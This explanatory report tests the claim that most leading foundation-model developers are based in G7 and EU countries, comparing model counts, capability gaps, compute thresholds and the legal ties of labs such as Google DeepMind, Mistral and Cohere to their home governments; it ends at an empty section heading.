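# Where leading AI developers and deployers are located, and which governments' policies matter most as a result

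## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable ones, and writing on AI governance often uses the location of those organisations to argue which governments' policies matter most. The argument is that most leading developers and deployers of foundation models are in the G7 and EU countries, so policy made there has the greatest effect. People who accept it have a reason to focus on, for example, EU or US policy and leave other governments for later.

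### Developers and deployers

A foundation model's developer is the organisation that trains it. A deployer uses an existing model in its own product, service or work. Training is the expensive part. *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, gives a conservative estimate of about $100 million for the cost of a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Deployment is much closer to ordinary software work, which is why far more organisations do it. Spotify's AI DJ and Microsoft's Bing search engine both ran on OpenAI's technology, according to *AI Foundation Models Explained*, a 2023 primer from the trade association CCIA.

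In the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the nearest term to "foundation model" is "general-purpose AI model", and whoever places one on the market is its "provider". Most foundation models count as general-purpose AI models, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*.

In a hypothetical case, an American lab trains a model. SAP, the German business-software company, builds it into a product for managing records, and a hospital in Lyon buys the product to summarise referral letters. The lab is the developer, the hospital is a deployer, and SAP is somewhere in between. The US government has authority over the lab, Germany and the EU over SAP, and France and the EU over the hospital. If the hospital later starts using the product for medical diagnosis, which the AI Act classes as a high-risk use, it can become a provider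 under the Act, with a provider's duties.

The two-way split between developers and deployers is a simplification. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann distinguishes four roles: model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further on their own data), integrators and deployers. Lawmakers also disagree about where one role ends. According to Hacker and colleagues, a Californian bill would have counted anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model as a developer. The two-way split is still good enough for most questions about location, because the lab and the final user are usually easy to locate.

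### The 31 countries

The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, France, Germany and Italy. It cannot make binding law. The EU is a union of 27 countries whose laws bind its members and companies that sell there. France, Germany and Italy belong to both groups, so together the two include 31 countries.

The EU also takes part in G7 summits in its own right, represented by the presidents of the European Commission and the European Council. But it is not one of the seven and never holds the group's rotating presidency. Writers often leave this distinction unclear. IoT World Today's *G7, Generative AI and the ‘Hiroshima AI process’* lists the EU after the countries without distinguishing it from them, and some academic papers call it a member.

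### Where the reasoning took shape

The argument seems to have developed over 2023 and 2024 without a clear originator. G7 leaders set up a joint process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. In a statement dated 30 October, the G7 (2023) singled out foundation models and stressed the need to manage their risks. The process also produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

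In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (February 2024), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues compared six government policies on foundation models, all from this one group of countries: the EU AI Act, the G7 code, Canada's voluntary code, and three American measures (an executive order, a bill in Congress and a set of commitments that companies made to the White House). They mentioned China's regulation of generative AI in their introduction but left it out of the comparison. They did not argue that the six policies matter more because of where developers are, so their sample is evidence only of which policies researchers were studying.

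Two months later, *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, by the trade economist Lippoldt (2024), examined both parts of the reasoning together, covering where leading AI firms are located and how their home countries regulate AI. From the 2,500 companies that spend the most on research and development worldwide, Lippoldt selected the 57 that industry analysts or AI industry bodies had identified as AI leaders, then added 22 AI start-ups worth $1 billion or more. He then counted AI policy measures, focusing on the firms' home countries.

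Lippoldt names China, the EU and the United States as the economies whose steps "may have a significant influence". He points to the size of their markets, their weight in international bodies, their industry associations and their trade measures, such as American export controls. Unlike the G7-and-EU grouping, his list includes China and leaves out Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

The claim appears explicitly later in 2024, in a report for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, Howell and Ifayemi (2024) wrote that the EU and the G7 include governments "hosting the majority of the world's leading foundation model developers and deployers", which makes policy there "particularly important". They gave no count or source. The claim was only one part of their argument for a narrower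 conclusion, that the EU and the G7 should align their codes of practice for developers. They also thought that these governments would find it easier to get information from the leading labs, and that early movers would influence the countries that legislate later. They warned against letting a small group of nations in the Global North set the agenda alone.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

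1. Most leading developers and deployers of foundation models are in the G7 and EU countries.
2. A government has most power over organisations in its own territory.
3. When a government uses that power, it changes what developers build and what people use worldwide.
4. So policy choices in the G7 and EU countries matter more than policy choices elsewhere.

Step 1 groups leading developers with leading deployers, but the two may be in different places. Leading developers are few, and anyone can count them once "leading" is defined. Leading deployers are harder to identify, because deployment happens nearly everywhere and "leading" could refer to users, revenue, or how much depends on their decisions. *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, 2024) describes "deployer states" as essentially the rest of the world. Finding that most developers are in the 31 countries would therefore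 tell us little about where deployers are.

Step 2 seems to hold as a general rule. A court can summon managers and seize assets within its jurisdiction. International law also lets a small state write rules for a foreign developer, but as Hacker and colleagues point out, that state can rarely reach the responsible people or their money. Only a few powerful regulators manage to enforce their rules abroad.

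The same reasoning gives every country some power, however, because every country has its own deployers. Hacker and colleagues expect local enforcement against deployers to work better than enforcement against big technology platforms has, because deployers will be numerous and will have an interest in their competitors obeying the law too. But a country without developers lacks leverage over how the lab trained the model, and they concede that deployers cannot fix every risk that starts in training. Steps 1 and 2 therefore make a decent case about developers and a much weaker one about deployers.

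Having AI developers in its territory also doesn't by itself give a government the capacity to oversee them. In 2024 the EU planned €46.5 million for its AI Office, while the United Kingdom had earmarked €116 million for its AI Safety Institute. But the AI Office had legal powers to demand documents and take enforcement action, whereas the British institute could test models only when developers agreed, as Howell and Ifayemi record.

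Step 3 is the most demanding. A developer facing a new rule at home might change its model for everyone, but it might instead make a separate version for one market or keep a product out of that market. Users elsewhere may not depend on that developer at all. China's regulator registered a first batch of 12 large language models in 2023, and Lippoldt notes that all 12 came from Chinese firms and institutions. A rule on American or French labs would not have directly changed those models.

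### The missing step

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the group's members either act together or each host a meaningful share of the developers. Otherwise, the group's combined share only shows that the members hosting the developers matter. For example, the United States and the African Union together would probably also host most leading developers, but that wouldn't make Lesotho's policies especially important.

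Lippoldt's two lists show how much this matters. Regrouped by the 31 countries, his counts come out as follows.

| Home country | Large R&D spenders | Start-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 18 | 56 |
| The other 30 G7 and EU countries | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| China | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| India, Israel and South Korea | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 57 | 22 | 79 |

The G7 and EU countries have 65 of the 79 firms, or 82 per cent, so step 1 easily holds. But the United States alone has 71 per cent of the 79, and the other 30 G7 and EU countries together have one firm fewer than China.

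These are rough figures, and Lippoldt calls the lists illustrative. They cover AI-intensive firms in general, so they include Duolingo and Shutterstock. Amazon is missing because the European spending data behind the longer list did not cover it. Three of the five EU firms on that list (Accenture, Medtronic and Seagate) count as European because they are registered in Ireland. A count of foundation models would be a better test, and the 2025 model counts show an even larger US share.

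Because hosting is so lopsided, the argument for the group as a whole depends on its 31 governments using their power jointly, and they are still some way from doing so. The EU's 27 members act together through the AI Act, but they host few of the developers. The G7 includes the country that hosts most of them, but its agreements take effect only if members choose to follow through. Its interest in joint action has also varied. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the governance of leading models was mostly absent from the discussions in Alberta that June. A year later, the heads of AI companies sat with the G7 leaders and proposed a common framework for setting standards, with oversight shared between governments and companies. A Brookings commentary, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*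 (2026), supports accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the results are binding.

### Two meanings of "matters most"

Suppose that all of this could be repaired. The conclusion would still be ambiguous, because a policy can matter in two quite different ways. One is reach, meaning how many developers the policy covers. The other is marginal effect, meaning how far outcomes differ from what would have happened without it. A government that hosts forty developers and orders them to do what all forty do already has great reach and no marginal effect. A government that hosts a single lab and makes it run a safety test that it would otherwise have skipped has changed something. As a crude formula:

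direct effect of a policy = number of developers covered × average change in what each one does

Location data bear only on the first factor, and they don't settle it, because some rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two governments with identical labs could cover quite different numbers of models if they set different thresholds. The American executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, while the AI Act presumes "systemic risk", and attaches extra duties, from 10^25, a tenth of that.

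A comparison by Bommasani and colleagues gives partial evidence on the second factor. They listed 100 items of information that a developer could disclose about a model and checked how many of them each of six policies called for. The AI Act called for 30, the bill in Congress 20, the G7 code 12, the Canadian code 9, the White House commitments 7 and the executive order 5. Twelve of the AI Act's requirements appeared in none of the other policies. The executive order was binding and came from the country with by far the most developers, yet it required the fewest disclosures, and only to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A count of requirements on paper is a poor measure of changed behaviour, and half of the six policies were voluntary. Still, these counts make it hard to treat hosting developers as a proxy for influence over them.

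Marginal effect is also harder to observe than reach, since it depends on what developers and other governments would have done anyway. The evidence on the G7 code, for example, is mixed. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* reports that the code aligned closely with policies every member already had, which suggests a small effect. But members of the European Parliament told the same think tank that the code had directly inspired parts of the AI Act, according to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*.

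Reach matters even when a government does nothing. If most leading developers are in one country, that government's decision to leave them unregulated affects more of them than any rule another government sets for developers based in its own country. Other governments then have to decide how much of the gap they can fill through rules for their own markets.

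## What share of leading models comes from the G7 and EU countries?

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), about 60 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025 came from G7 and EU countries, and nearly all of those came from the United States. The report, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, bases these figures on the database of Epoch AI, a research group. The group calls a model "notable" if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations. Epoch picks the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive.

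For 2025, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong have one each. That makes 89 credits, and the share of the G7 and EU countries is:

(50 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 89 = 53 / 89 ≈ 60%

Without the United States, the other 30 countries have 3 of the 89, or about 3 per cent.

These figures count credits rather than models. Stanford HAI credits a country with a model when at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in Boston and Toronto counts once for the United States and once for Canada.

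The total of 89 is also incomplete, because the country chart shows only selected places. The same chapter counts 95 models, so at least six must be credited to places the chart leaves out. Few of these can belong to the group, because a companion chart credits Europe as a whole with two models, matching the one French and one British model already counted. Japan is therefore the only member that could be missing. If none of the six is Japanese, the group's share falls to 53 of 95, or 56 per cent.

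### Developers instead of models

The claim under examination is about leading developers, and a country with one prolific lab can host many models but few developers. Stanford HAI also counts models by organisation. Fifteen organisations released two or more notable models in 2025:

| Home country | Organisations, with notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (19), Google (12), Anthropic (7), xAI (5), Meta (3), University of Illinois (3), Nvidia (2) |
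| China | Alibaba (11), DeepSeek (4), Tsinghua University (4), ByteDance (3), Moonshot (3), Z.ai (3), MiniMax (2) |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (4) |

On this count, the G7 and EU countries host 7 of the 15, slightly less than half, and all seven are American. The result is sensitive to where one draws the line. Among organisations with five or more models, four of the five are American and Alibaba is the exception. But no cut-off of two or more brings in a developer from Europe, Canada or Japan. (Stanford HAI files Google DeepMind, the London-based lab, under Google.)

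Most leading developers are in the G7 and EU countries if only the most prolific labs are counted, but this is doubtful for a slightly longer list.

### Other counts

The China Academy of Urban Planning and Design used Epoch's database for a report on global cities. 吴's *全球大模型都出自哪些城市？* (2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai about which cities the world's large models come from, gives the results. Epoch recorded 169 notable models from January 2025 to September 2026, and the academy assigned each one to the country where the publisher's parent company is registered. The United States had 94 and China had 60. Together with South Korea, they accounted for 98.2 per cent of the total.

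That percentage implies about 12 models from South Korea and only three from all other countries combined. Even if all three came from G7 or EU countries, the group would have 97 of the 169 models, or 57 per cent.

The institute's figures are even more concentrated by city, with all 169 models coming from 11 cities or city regions. The San Francisco Bay Area had 74, Hangzhou 27 and Beijing 24, together about three quarters of the total. The Bay Area alone produced more than the whole of China. California, which has its own law on frontier models, has therefore produced far more notable models than the 30 non-American members of the group put together. The Bay Area also has 44.6 per cent of AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) and 84.6 per cent of their combined value.

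Epoch also publishes a count of "large-scale" models, those that took more than 10^23 operations to train. This threshold is low, a thousandth of the 10^26 used in the American executive order of 2023. In its summary, Epoch attributes over half of these models to the United States and a quarter to China, compared with 45 models for the EU and 42 for the United Kingdom.

The data behind Epoch's own chart do not match that summary. They run to September 2025 and, read as stacked layers, they add up to 453 models:

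- 169 from China
- 151 from the United States
- 9 from the United Kingdom
- 61 from other single countries
- 63 from developers in more than one country

The summary and the chart presumably reflect different versions of the database. The G7 and EU share in the chart is between 35 per cent (the American and British models alone) and 63 per cent (if every model in the last two categories also belonged to the group), so the chart doesn't show whether the group has a majority.

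*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Piyush Akimitsu's study of concentration in the AI supply chain, also puts China first. It counts 164 "frontier" models in Epoch's data for 2025, of which 79 were Chinese, 68 American and 17 from other countries. If all 17 came from other G7 and EU countries, the G7 and EU would have 85 of the 164, or 52 per cent. But South Korea, which is in neither group, had five notable models that year, and if at least four of the 17 were Korean, the G7 and EU share would be below half. On this count, the first step of the argument probably fails.

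However, "frontier" is too broad a label for 164 models in one year. Stanford HAI listed only 95 models for the same year, even though its standard, "notable", is lower.

The counts disagree about who is ahead, but they agree about how few countries matter. Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the results. One divided by that sum gives an effective number of countries, meaning how many equal-sized producers would be just as concentrated:

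effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Stanford HAI's credits and the planning institute's figures both give about 2.3 countries. Akimitsu's 2025 count gives between 2.4 and 2.5. His own index implies a fall from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models through July.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement between counts comes from their criteria for including a model. Lists that require some distinction, such as a record score or many citations, favour the United States. China does better on longer lists, which give more weight to the number of releases. It has 34 per cent of Stanford HAI's credits, 37 per cent of the models in Epoch's large-scale chart and 48 per cent of Akimitsu's sample.

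The shares also depend on how each source assigns models to countries. Stanford HAI uses where the authors work, Epoch's large-scale count uses where the developer has its headquarters, and the planning institute uses where the parent company is registered. Epoch AI has listed Google DeepMind's models under different countries. Gemini 3 Pro appears under the United Kingdom in the data for *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while Gemini 3.5 Flash appears under the United States in a later comparison of open and closed models.

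If all 12 of Google's notable models from 2025 were credited to the United Kingdom instead of the United States, the group's total would stay at 53 and its share would not change. The United States would drop to 38, and the other 30 countries would rise from 3 credits to 15, or 17 per cent. No other single decision about attribution would raise the non-American members' count as much.

Double counting has a smaller effect on the totals, but it makes the counts harder to compare. Epoch puts joint work by developers from different countries in a separate "multinational" category, which contains 63 of the 453 large-scale models. Under Stanford HAI's rule, such a model would usually count once for each country involved.

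The last problem is that Stanford HAI's AI Index revises its past counts, which makes comparisons between editions misleading. The 2024 edition counted 61 notable models from the United States, 21 from the EU and 15 from China for 2023. The 2025 edition counted 40 from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe for 2024. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major area between 2024 and 2025, but comparing its count of 30 Chinese models with the previous edition's 15 would suggest that China's output doubled.

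Both can be true only if Epoch has since added many older models, and Stanford HAI confirms that Epoch adds them continually. If China released 30 notable models in 2025 and that was a decline, the current database must contain at least 31 Chinese models for 2024, more than twice the earlier figure. By the same reasoning, it must contain at least 51 American models for 2024, up from 40. It is safer to compare totals within the 2026 edition, which lists 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025.

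The figures for 2025 will probably grow as the 2024 figures did. If Epoch adds 11 American and 16 Chinese models, the smallest revisions consistent with those changes, the G7 and EU share will fall from 60 to 55 per cent, still a majority.

### How many models a rule on domestic developers would reach

The counts show what share of the world's leading models a rule would cover if it applied only to developers in the territory of the governments that adopt it, depending on which governments those are. Where a source does not list smaller countries separately, the table gives the lowest and highest possible values.

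| Who adopts the rule | Stanford HAI, 2025 (89 credits) | Planning institute, Jan 2025 to Sept 2026 (169 models) | Akimitsu, 2025 (164 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 50 (56%) | 94 (56%) | 68 (41%) |
| The other 30 G7 and EU countries | 3 (3%) | 0–3 (0–2%) | 0–17 (0–10%) |
| All 31 countries | 53 (60%) | 94–97 (56–57%) | 68–85 (41–52%) |
| All 31 countries and China | 83 (93%) | 154–157 (91–93%) | 147–164 (90–100%) |

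Once the United States has adopted a rule, extending it to the other 30 G7 and EU countries would cover three more credits on Stanford HAI's figures. That may mean fewer than three more models, since the US rule would already cover any that also had American authors. Adding South Korea would cover five more credits, and adding China would cover 30 more. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover 80 of the 89 credits, or 90 per cent.

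Based on hosting alone, the natural grouping is the United States, or the United States and China, rather than the G7 and the EU. The calculation leaves out market-access rules, which bind foreign companies that want to sell in a territory, so it is not evidence against the EU's ability to regulate American labs through them.

It also gives every model equal weight. A rule that covered only 3 per cent of models could matter a great deal if those models were the best in the world.

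### Counting by capability

On the available evidence, American labs make the top-ranked models, and Chinese labs are some months behind.

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 per cent, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's report. Lynch adds that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the leading US model in February 2025. In May 2023, the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

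A gap as small as 2.7 per cent is hard to interpret, because when the best models all score close to the maximum on a test, a large difference in ability can show up as a few points. Several researchers therefore express the gap as a lag, estimating how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas, including cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models about two months old.

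CAISI's method treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On the resulting scale, 200 points means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so:

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times DeepSeek's. The gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known science test, where GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek 90 per cent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44 per cent.

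Eight months seems the more credible figure for the DeepSeek model, even though CAISI is an American government agency with an interest in the comparison. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Private tests are also harder to train for, by accident or on purpose.

Epoch AI reached a similar long-run estimate using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier over that period was American. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Lynch's account of the lead changing hands, probably because the two rankings measure different things. It may also depend on treating Gemini as American.

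More recent evidence suggests a shorter lag. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap roughly estimates China's lag, though it excludes any closed Chinese models that are better.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) went through the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose these tests itself, and DeepSeek's experience with CAISI is a reason to discount the results somewhat. After the announcement, the German broadcaster DW (2026)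 described China's lag as "just a few months".

American labs have released stronger models since then. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on figures that Anthropic published in December, gives the latest scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 186.3 |
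| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 179.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 177.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 176.4 |

Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at the settings available to the public, so the ranking of the two companies is uncertain. The scores also don't show where Google or the Chinese labs rank. They show that the strongest public model is noticeably weaker than the strongest model in existence. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Comparing only public models may therefore understate the American lead, unless Chinese labs' unreleased models are as far ahead of their public ones.

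The G7 and EU share depends on how "leading" is defined, because China is four to eight months behind the front. If "leading" means at the very front, the group's share is close to 100 per cent, but almost all of it comes from the United States rather than the other 30 countries. If it means within a year of the front, Chinese models count too, and the group's share drops towards the figures in the model counts.

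### Using training compute to find the frontier

Some researchers use training compute instead of rankings to decide which countries host a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places that influence how AI is deployed or regulated but host no frontier developer. It excludes any country with a locally headquartered developer that had trained a general-purpose model using at least 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from California's law on frontier models.

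Their sample of 31 countries includes all the EU member states, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the United States has a frontier developer. They call France and Canada boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general-purpose models but, on current estimates, use less compute than the threshold.

The United States easily passes this test. Our World in Data (2026) reports that the highest estimate in Epoch's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models with the seven highest estimates all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

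Anthropic is missing from that list, although it makes some of the most capable models in the world. In December 2026, its chief science officer gave part of the reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026): most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

So a model can be at the frontier and still fail the compute test. If a French lab had trained a model as capable as one of those Claude models, and just as efficiently, France would still count as a country without a frontier developer, even though its government would have authority over one of the best models in the world.

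Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest could still be above the line. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above it. If so, Anthropic would pass the test because of a few models.

But the threshold will get worse with time. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that training methods developed since then make each operation count for about three times as much. On those guesses, a lab could now build an equally capable model with:

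3 × 10^26 / 3 = 10^26 operations

A model that was well above the compute threshold when Anthropic trained it would be right at the threshold if trained a few months later, with no loss of ability. Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. But he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research overall.

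The estimates are also uncertain. Labs usually keep their training compute secret, and about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. Lowering the threshold that far could change which countries count as hosts.

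The compute test leaves out France and Canada, which is probably the right result anyway. Each had one notable model in 2025, and no French or Canadian model has reached the frontier on Epoch's index since 2023. Those facts are better evidence for excluding the two countries than an estimate of how much compute Mistral or Cohere used.

A more direct test would be whether a country has a lab whose best model is within a set number of months of the world's best. Only the United States clearly qualifies with a limit of three months, but China also qualifies with a limit of nine, on all the average estimates of its lag. Choosing the limit requires judging how much an older model can still do, and the choice should depend on the policy. A rule about the newest dangerous capabilities might need a short limit, and a rule about fraud a much longer one.

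However, no limit on months would settle whether to count the United Kingdom. Schwab and colleagues can leave it out only by treating Google DeepMind as part of an American company.

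## In what sense is a lab located in a country?

Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its owner is in California, so the British and American governments can both claim to be its home government. Other labs' locations are also ambiguous, because "located in a country" can refer to at least six ties between a lab and a country, each of which gives the government a different kind of power.

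| Tie | What it lets a government do | How hard it is for a lab to change |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Set directors' duties and contest changes to the company's structure | Easy on paper, but the old government may have a say |
| Headquarters | Question managers, demand documents, collect fines | Hard, because senior people have to move |
| Parent company | Give orders to the owner, which controls the lab's budget and releases | Takes a sale or a spin-off |
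| Research staff | Grant or refuse visas, set employment law, restrict travel | Slow |
| Training computers | Inspect or close a site, control its permits and electricity | Months, if there is spare capacity elsewhere |
| Chip supply | Refuse export licences | Close to impossible for the best chips |

Incorporation can give a state influence over a company, even one that does little else there, as is the case for many American companies incorporated in Delaware. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object only after OpenAI accepted conditions. One was that its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

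Who owns a computer can matter as much as where it is. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a court can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. A European lab that rents computers in Europe from an American cloud company is therefore affected by US law as well as European law.

How soon a lab's employees can join a competitor also depends on local employment law. California courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, whereas English courts uphold them if they are reasonable. A researcher who resigns in London may therefore have to wait months before joining a rival, while a colleague in California can start the next day.

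### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and two others founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, which develops the Gemini models.

Google DeepMind has ties to both Britain and the United States. DeepMind began as a British company, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation headquartered in Mountain View. Its researchers work on both sides of the Atlantic. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs, in its own data centres, most of which are in the United States.

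The British government has some power over DeepMind. British courts can summon the people who run the lab, and regulators can examine what it does with British data. In 2017 the UK's data-protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. The finding was against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally responsible for the data.

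Britain has less power over who owns the lab. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let ministers block takeovers of British AI companies or attach conditions to them. But the law applies only to deals made since November 2020, so the government can't reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. If Google were buying DeepMind today, the government could require, for example, that certain research stay in London. Google's ownership has mattered in practice. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one.

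Suppose the United States and the United Kingdom each wanted to stop the next Gemini model and had passed the laws needed to do so. The United States could order Alphabet to halt the training run, and Alphabet could apply that order to all its staff and data centres, including those in Britain. The United Kingdom could forbid the work in London and keep the finished model off the British market, but the company could carry on in California. Losing the London researchers would probably delay the model, perhaps badly, but would be unlikely to stop it.

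It seems right to count Google DeepMind as American, as Schwab and colleagues did, when asking who can change or block a release. But that understates Britain's position on other questions. If the British government wants to learn how the best models work, or to hire people who have built them, it gains a lot from having several thousand of the relevant people in London. Crediting Google's 12 notable models of 2025 wholly to either country therefore leaves out either American control over releases or British access to expertise.

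### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral AI has more of its ties in one country. It is headquartered in Paris and has no parent company, but its funding comes from many countries. Mistral's September 2026 announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, reports a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. The other investors include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and American firms such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, belongs to the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026).

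The round made headlines as a Korean-led deal, but it can't have given Samsung control by itself. Mistral's valuation of just over €21 billion includes the new money, so all the investors in the round together bought at most:

3 / 21 ≈ 14%

Samsung's stake must be even smaller. Investors can negotiate board seats or vetoes beyond what their stake alone would give them, but these figures give no reason to count South Korea as a home government of Mistral.

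Mistral's computing is also increasingly based in Europe. The company trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. It offers a version that it runs there without depending on other digital providers, which should avoid the CLOUD Act problem. Mistral released the model's weights in October 2026 and ranked it as the best open-weight model for coding, although it tied with a Chinese rival, GLM-5.3, on one of the indices Mistral cited.

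Mistral still depends on the United States for chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia processors (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). Microsoft now also depends on Mistral, having agreed to use part of its European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). This gives France and the EU a little physical control over an American company's computing.

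Even Mistral's nationality doesn't determine where the models it offers run or who developed them. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes a service that lets customers choose processing in Europe or the United States. The same platform offers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A French customer can therefore use a Chinese model on a French company's computers, which contain American chips. The French government has authority over that service, even though the model was trained under the Chinese government's authority.

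In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha of Germany, subject to approval by regulators. The merged company would have more than 1,000 employees and, according to Cohere, headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. The plan, or at least its description, seems to have changed since the companies first announced it in April, when Hemmadi (2026) reported that the headquarters would be in Canada and that Cohere would remain Canadian-owned.

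Much of the new money and computing is German. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, has committed €500 million, and its cloud business will supply computing power. Schwarz is also building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A consortium backed by Canada's government may also provide $3 billion, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026).

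If the merger goes through, Germany and the EU will gain more power over Cohere, which was previously a Canadian developer. The total number of developers in G7 and EU countries will stay the same because, as The Decoder notes, Aleph Alpha had already given up trying to build large language models. But Cohere could more easily escape a Canadian rule it disliked by moving work to the second head office it would have.

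### A company that left China

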